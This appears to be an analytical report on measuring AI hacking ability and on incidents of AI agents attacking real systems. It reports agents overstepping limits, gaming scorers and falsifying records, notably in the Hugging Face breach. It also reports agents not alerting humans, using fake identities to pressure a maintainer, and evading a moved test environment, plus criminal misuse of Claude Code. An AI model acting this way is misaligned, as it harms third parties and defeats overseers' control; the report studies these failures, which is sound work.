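METR developed the method mainly for software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. METR then gives an AI agent six tries at every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

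*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose *h* is three hours and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds on 50% of three-hour tasks, 80% of 45-minute tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 45 minutes.

A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, whom METR compares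 to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the system would probably finish sooner.

### Three series

AISI applies the method to its short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It usually reports the 80% horizon, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

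Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, studied AI hacking ability using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that the best models of February 2026 succeeded half the time at tasks that take experts a little over three hours, as quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* in a year, so small differences in *d* produce large differences in the horizon after a year or two. The table's METR figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

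| Series | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| METR, software, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| METR, software, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| AISI, hacking, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
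| Lyptus, hacking, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 5.5 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. METR and Lyptus both get steeper trends when they leave out older models, which suggests that growth sped up around 2024. When AISI recalculated METR's trend at 80% success, starting with the first reasoning model in late 2024, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7. METR's 89-day figure is the least certain of its three doubling times because it covers the shortest period. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements a few weeks after publishing them.

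The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Estimates of absolute horizons are even less reliable. In June 2025, Sean Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons*, a forerunner of the Lyptus study, found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Continuing that trend for eight months would have given less than 20 minutes, but Lyptus measured three hours. Most of the gap probably comes from changes in the method, since Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task. His doubling time was nevertheless close to Lyptus's.

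By May 2026, the newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had both substantially outperformed AISI's February trend, which had a doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### What a larger token budget adds

Lyptus capped its main tests at two million tokens per task. Raising the cap to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the recent doubling time Lyptus found, the same 3.4-fold gain from better models would take about ten months.

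The gain may be somewhat exaggerated. According to the third-party summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so the model got a second try as well as a bigger budget. A second try alone would have turned some failures into successes. The summary also puts the longest tasks in the suite at about 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the last data point.

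Other tests also found that larger budgets improve performance. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the attack needed no special skill to get this improvement. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the Cybench hacking puzzles with a spending cap of $0.80 and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10.

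AISI's seven-model comparison also shows that models improved even when their token budget stayed the same. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the 32-step company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, eighteen months later.

AISI finds that recent models benefit most from extra tokens, so a fixed token cap probably makes growth look slower than it is. An attacker who can pay for more tokens doesn't have to wait for the next model to get better results.

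Safeguards can distort a trend even more than a token cap. In the *Beyond Success Rate* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts and solved the other 9.4%. A trend line through such scores would show hacking ability falling sharply in mid-2026.

### When models solve the longest tasks

Researchers can estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80% only if the model fails often enough on the longer tasks. AISI's longest task takes a person about 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

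With *b* set to 1 in the curve above, a model with a 100-hour horizon would succeed at 89% of 12-hour tasks, and one with a 1,000-hour horizon would succeed at 99%. Six tasks are too few to tell these models apart. AISI keeps the 2.5 million token cap partly to produce enough failures to fit a curve, and says that without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

METR had the same problem with software tasks. It calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

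Simulated networks provide longer tasks, but AISI had only two when it published its trend in May, too few to fit a curve. Estimates of how long these networks take a human are also rough. In its seven-model study, AISI estimated 14 hours of expert work for its company network, but it later gave about 20 hours for The Last Ones, a network with the same number of steps. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were improving faster than anyone could build tests for them.

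METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the models as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

Longer tasks are also harder to define. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that most projects lasting months can be at least partly divided in this way, since teams split them into pieces. If agents could split projects as well as people do, an agent able to do 80-hour tasks might manage far larger ones, and its measured time horizon would jump. Cotra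 doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. In hacking, it is easy to divide up a search for flaws in a thousand programs, but much harder to divide an attack on a single network, where each step depends on what the attacker has already found.

### Forecasts that proved too low

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the exact number literally, but she noted that the model had at least once solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. METR could not have tested either prediction with the task suite it had at the time.

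AISI has underestimated the pace of progress at least twice. It estimated a doubling time of eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months about three months later, and the next two leading models beat the new trend as well. It then wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

A third case is the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the model solved too much of the test suite for a precise figure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

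These misses are a good reason not to assume that progress will soon stop. They are weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate progress, because they all concern models released in 2026, and one unexpected jump can make several forecasts wrong at once. Forecasters have also overestimated results. Those surveyed about the 2025 laboratory trial predicted that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the core sequence, but 5% did.

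Growth may also accelerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an investigation at Anthropic in which METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If hacking ability sped up by the same factor of two, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about ten weeks, and it would grow 34-fold in a year instead of sixfold. But the investigation covered general ability at a single company, its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress. The hacking results of 2026 may also already include some of the speedup.

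In December, after the Zero Energy results, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The statement is accurate, but a slowdown would be hard to detect with tests that the best models already pass every time.

### Reasons not to extend the line

The statistical criticisms affect the size of the horizons more than their growth rate. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though it often comes from a few attempts or an educated guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of about four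 months, that would shift the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about five months. The growth rate could be biased, however, if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. So some of the rapid growth in 2024 took less improvement than it seemed to. This doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes on METR's tasks.

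A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. METR found that a model's 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of its 50% horizon. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would take another nine to 12 months to go from a 50% to an 80% success rate on tasks of the same length. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. Reliability matters most to an attacker who might set off an alarm with each failure.

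Time horizons also depend on tasks that a program can score. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects for tidy problems and leaves out much of what makes real work hard. He points to OpenAI's records of its internal work, where the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extended trend line predicted. Those records are also selective, because employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may attempt messier work as models improve. METR's new tasks provide some support for Naam. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

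Naam's objection is weaker for the parts of hacking that a program can check, such as whether an exploit works, than for choosing a target, judging what stolen information is worth, or staying unnoticed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into systems but no better at evading detection. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling while an attacker's chances against a well-monitored company rose much more slowly.

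None of the hacking series includes defenders who respond. AISI warns that its trend does not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems, or when they will reach any particular threshold. Defenders can also use the same models, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that capture-the-flag tasks measure the gain to attackers but not any gain to defenders.

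Finally, growth may slow because one of its causes runs out. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up as developers moved computation into reinforcement learning, and will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes a sizable share of the total. For example, a developer that raised the share from 1% to 50% would use fifty times as much computation for reinforcement learning without increasing the total. After that, the share could at most double, and further growth would have to come from more total computation or better methods. The argument is plausible, but the hacking results of 2026 show no sign of the slowdown yet.

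For self-contained hacking tasks, a reasonable central guess is that ability will grow three- to sixfold over another year. The series agree on the direction, and errors in measuring how long tasks take humans barely change the slope. Extending the trend two years is much riskier, because the hacking estimates in the table then range from about fivefold to 34-fold. These trends can't predict when agents will reliably defeat a competent security team, because nobody has measured the starting point for that ability.

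### How soon open-weight models catch up

Progress in the best closed models matters more if anyone can soon download a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the delay by matching each open-weight model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, a gap of four months. On the simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a gap of almost seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, and Lyptus had found a gap of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

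If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, being four to seven months behind the leader means having a time horizon roughly a third to just over half as long.

The delay varies widely between tasks, which a single figure conceals. In July and August 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI published joint tests of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. But on 41 tasks that involved building attacks on known browser flaws, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so on 20 of these tasks on average.

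Open-weight models are especially suited to misuse because, after release, the developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI also got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes the same point about GLM-5.2.

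Open-weight models are also cheap. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts could make up for the weaker model's unreliability, but they would not help at a step it can never complete.

The delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra began to reach users in September 2026, so with a delay of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When a developer restricts its best model to selected customers,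 an open-weight model may be the first model of that ability available to most people.

### Why weapons work has no comparable trend

Nobody has published a doubling time for AI help with biological or chemical weapons, partly because the data are much harder to collect than for hacking. AISI can run a new model on dozens of hacking tasks, several times each, and count the successes automatically. The main laboratory trial of AI help took eight weeks and 153 beginners to produce nine completions of the core sequence, and developers had replaced the models before the results came out. A trial would need about 870 people to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. Plotting a trend would take several such trials, because each would give only one data point.

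The time a person takes to finish a task is also a poor measure of its difficulty in a laboratory. A task may take two weeks because cells grow slowly, but need a scientist's skill for only a few hours. By task length, an easy experiment with a long wait would look harder than a delicate one that takes an afternoon.

Researchers therefore measure how much AI helps with biology in other ways, such as test scores compared with those of experts, the share of novices who write a workable plan, and success at particular laboratory tasks. AISI's study of written protocols, described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, compared novices with and without AI at a single point in time, so it cannot show how quickly the advantage is growing. Written test scores cover several years, but a percentage cannot keep doubling, and high scores have not reliably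 predicted success in the laboratory.

The growth rate in hacking also can't be assumed to hold in other fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several of them, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AISI says its estimate of the open-weight delay applies only to hacking. An open-weight model four months behind the leading models in hacking could be further behind them in biology, or not behind at all.

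## AI agents that broke into real systems without authorisation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Over the following months, Anthropic, AISI and others disclosed more cases in which agents under test had attacked real systems. Most of these agents had been told to hack something, but not the systems they attacked. The incidents are therefore evidence of propensity as well as ability, though it is debatable how much of the blame belongs to the models rather than the people who set up the tests.

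### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent had to use a specified software flaw to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with its hacking filters switched off, intending to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

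METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the trouble to tasks that were impossible because agents could not break in through the specified flaw. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could leave messages for other agents on an internal server that supplied them all with software. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

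The agents soon worked out the hidden strings for their tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and assumed the scorer would also check how they had found the strings. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

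The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 11 they got into the company's internal systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from their first commands on one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private repositories, but it never went into use.

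The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to agents, some running on a second unreleased model, that had taken control of parts of its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised on July 20 that the two cases were probably connected.

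Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the same server since May, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It replaced the server, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The agents had a new message board running the next day.

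### Why the agents joined in

METR's main evidence about the agents' motives is the reasoning they wrote as they worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main aim for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main aim for about 30%.

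OpenAI's report instead says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. The two aims overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it. METR also did not check the classifications in detail. But if METR is right, protecting the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because most of the agents were mainly looking for something else.

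The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed. Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did but rarely stopped it from attacking. One agent acknowledged the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and refused to take part. A third decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

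No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. One reason the agents gave for not reporting the problem was that it was not their task.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the others. Coordinators looked for agents with little of their token budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts. This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing its own score, though many of the volunteers already expected to fail. OpenAI thinks that training with an official teamwork tool taught its models that cooperation helps, and that they carried the habit over to unofficial channels.

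At least 96 transcripts contain records that agents deliberately falsified. All the examples METR found were small tests of the technique, and the agents said their purpose was to fool the automated scorer. METR found only a few weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious changes.

A search like this could easily miss skilful concealment. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the analysis. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. The model also often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made METR's account too charitable.

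OpenAI's terms left out two important questions: how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should answer both and could take weeks or months.

### Breaches during tests by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, had supplied the test networks. In every case the model was working on a capture-the-flag task, and Anthropic had told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic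 and Irregular.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database, gaining access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

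Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, intending a fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered.

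In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the system was real and unrelated to its task, and stopped without being prompted.

Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting its review. It tried to contact the organisations on July 27 but had reached only two by the time it published its account. Neither had noticed the intrusion, even though the models had used basic techniques. One of the incidents dated back to April.

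Besides Anthropic, Irregular's affected customers included OpenAI and Meta, according to *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026). Irregular was testing their models when some of its simulated networks turned out to be connected to the internet. Centers criticises Irregular for not disclosing how bad the problem was. The lack of disclosure matters most for Meta, because Anthropic has described its own cases in detail.

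### An open-source project and a mathematics site

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in late July in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

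In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

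AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it. General network security monitoring caught the agent, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the test as it ran.

Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The difference may be partly due to chance, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

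andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, describes the most recent case, an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task. Without telling them to hack anything, it asked them for the official answers to problems in the FrontierMath collection that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up.

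On October 20, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, for administrators' credentials and private test records. Some posed as staff. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to message its employees. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and tried more than 200 times to access the records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Google did not run the experiment, so the case is evidence about how its model may behave, not about Google's own testing.

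### Faulty tests or overreaching agents

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told its models to attack, had not told them where to stop, and had wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. These exercises normally include realistic details, so a target that looked real did not prove that the models had been misinformed. A human contestant given the same false information might well have attacked the same company.

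That defence is stronger for the start of each incident than for what followed. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to to publish its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. Encouragingly, the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but Anthropic rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish a trend.

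The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain by false information, because OpenAI's agents knew which flaw they were supposed to use and wrote that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned, but describes the circumstances as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents astray.

The impossible tasks clearly mattered. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But impossible tasks only explain why the agents were stuck, not why they overstepped, since they could have reported that the task was broken or submitted a failure. AISI likewise found that a faulty prompt had made its challenge look impossible in some runs, but that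 agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI's training records are the best evidence that the problem goes beyond hacking tests. In May, an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break into the software server to get online. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the site did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Neither task involved hacking. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over the course of one training run for the research model behind most of the attack, and that the model had sometimes earned rewards for it. Training therefore appears to have strengthened the tendency that the faulty tests then exposed.

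The way a company deploys a model can suppress this tendency. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by as much as a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and software that customers use. This is the strongest evidence for blaming the set-up, because the same models behaved much better in a different one. But if 3% of runs went wrong without these measures, 300 in every million would still go wrong after a hundredfold reduction.

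In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that instructions cannot make up for weak infrastructure, because a persistent agent may find any path that the builders overlooked. His argument holds whichever explanation is right. Better-sealed tests would solve the problem if the set-up were the whole explanation, but if the models also tend to overstep, similar behaviour could appear wherever an agent has a difficult goal, broad access and little supervision. AISI says there is no clear indication of this outside testing so far.

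These incidents do not give a reliable estimate of how often agents would break into real systems without authorisation. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but a run is weak evidence unless the model was stuck and could reach a real target. At OpenAI, the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched, but nearly all the agents already active on the message board joined in. The likelihood seems to depend heavily on what an agent encounters.

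In September, The Next Web reported on an AISI experiment that tested models repeatedly under the same conditions, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside the limits of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack, which nobody had asked for, involved tampering with software that others rely on.

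These figures cover only completed attacks, and Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so its higher rate doesn't mean it is nearly five times as willing to overstep. If both models had tried in 30% of runs, the result would be the same if Astra succeeded almost every time and Sol about one time in five. Completed attacks are what matter to the potential victims, and a model that becomes more capable without becoming more restrained will complete more of them.

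## Use by real attackers, and whether hacking could kill many people

People have also deliberately used AI agents to attack others. Anthropic caught a criminal and a state-backed group doing so in 2025, and British officials report a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026. Victims are known to have lost money, data and time, but no one has shown that any of these attacks killed anyone. Most of the evidence on whether hacking could kill thousands comes from older attacks that involved no AI.

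### Extortion and espionage in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose what to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought the same work would previously have needed a team.

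Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group it called GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. It tried to hack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

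Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve an attack on a system Claude had surveyed, or to decide which data to keep. Claude's mistakes slowed the operation down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check what it told them.

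If staff time limits a spying agency, an AI agent that does 80 to 90% of the work lets the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. But the percentage does not show that each operation became more likely to succeed. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the 30 targets it would have broken into without Claude, so outsiders can't use the campaign to measure uplift.

Security researchers doubted Anthropic's account almost immediately. Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that spies could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could. Anthropic first claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The company had a commercial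 interest in making its model sound powerful, although reporting that the model had helped foreign spies could also hurt its reputation.

Tentler's doubt now looks weaker, because within months models could complete long simulated intrusions on their own. Beaumont's criticism still stands, since the abilities of 2026 models don't show what an older model did in 2025. In another case, the security company CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 2026). The organisations attacked were not necessarily breached.

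### Free attack tools in late 2026

The recent rise in Britain comes more from free software than from spies. Developers built agent programs such as ARTEX and Cairn for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, criminals soon adopted these programs, often pairing them with open-weight models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The company Infrawatch found such tools running on 8,105 machines, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

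The NCSC says several incidents since September have knocked services offline or given attackers a foothold in a network. The attackers mostly relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs, and didn't need clever exploits or even published software flaws. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports the agency's view that the AI tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

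Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even if attackers gain no new abilities. Suppose an attack on a small business has a 1% chance of succeeding and a success is worth $5,000 to the attacker. Each attempt is then worth $50 on average. If an attempt costs $100 of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth making, but if an agent can do it for $1, every such business becomes a target.

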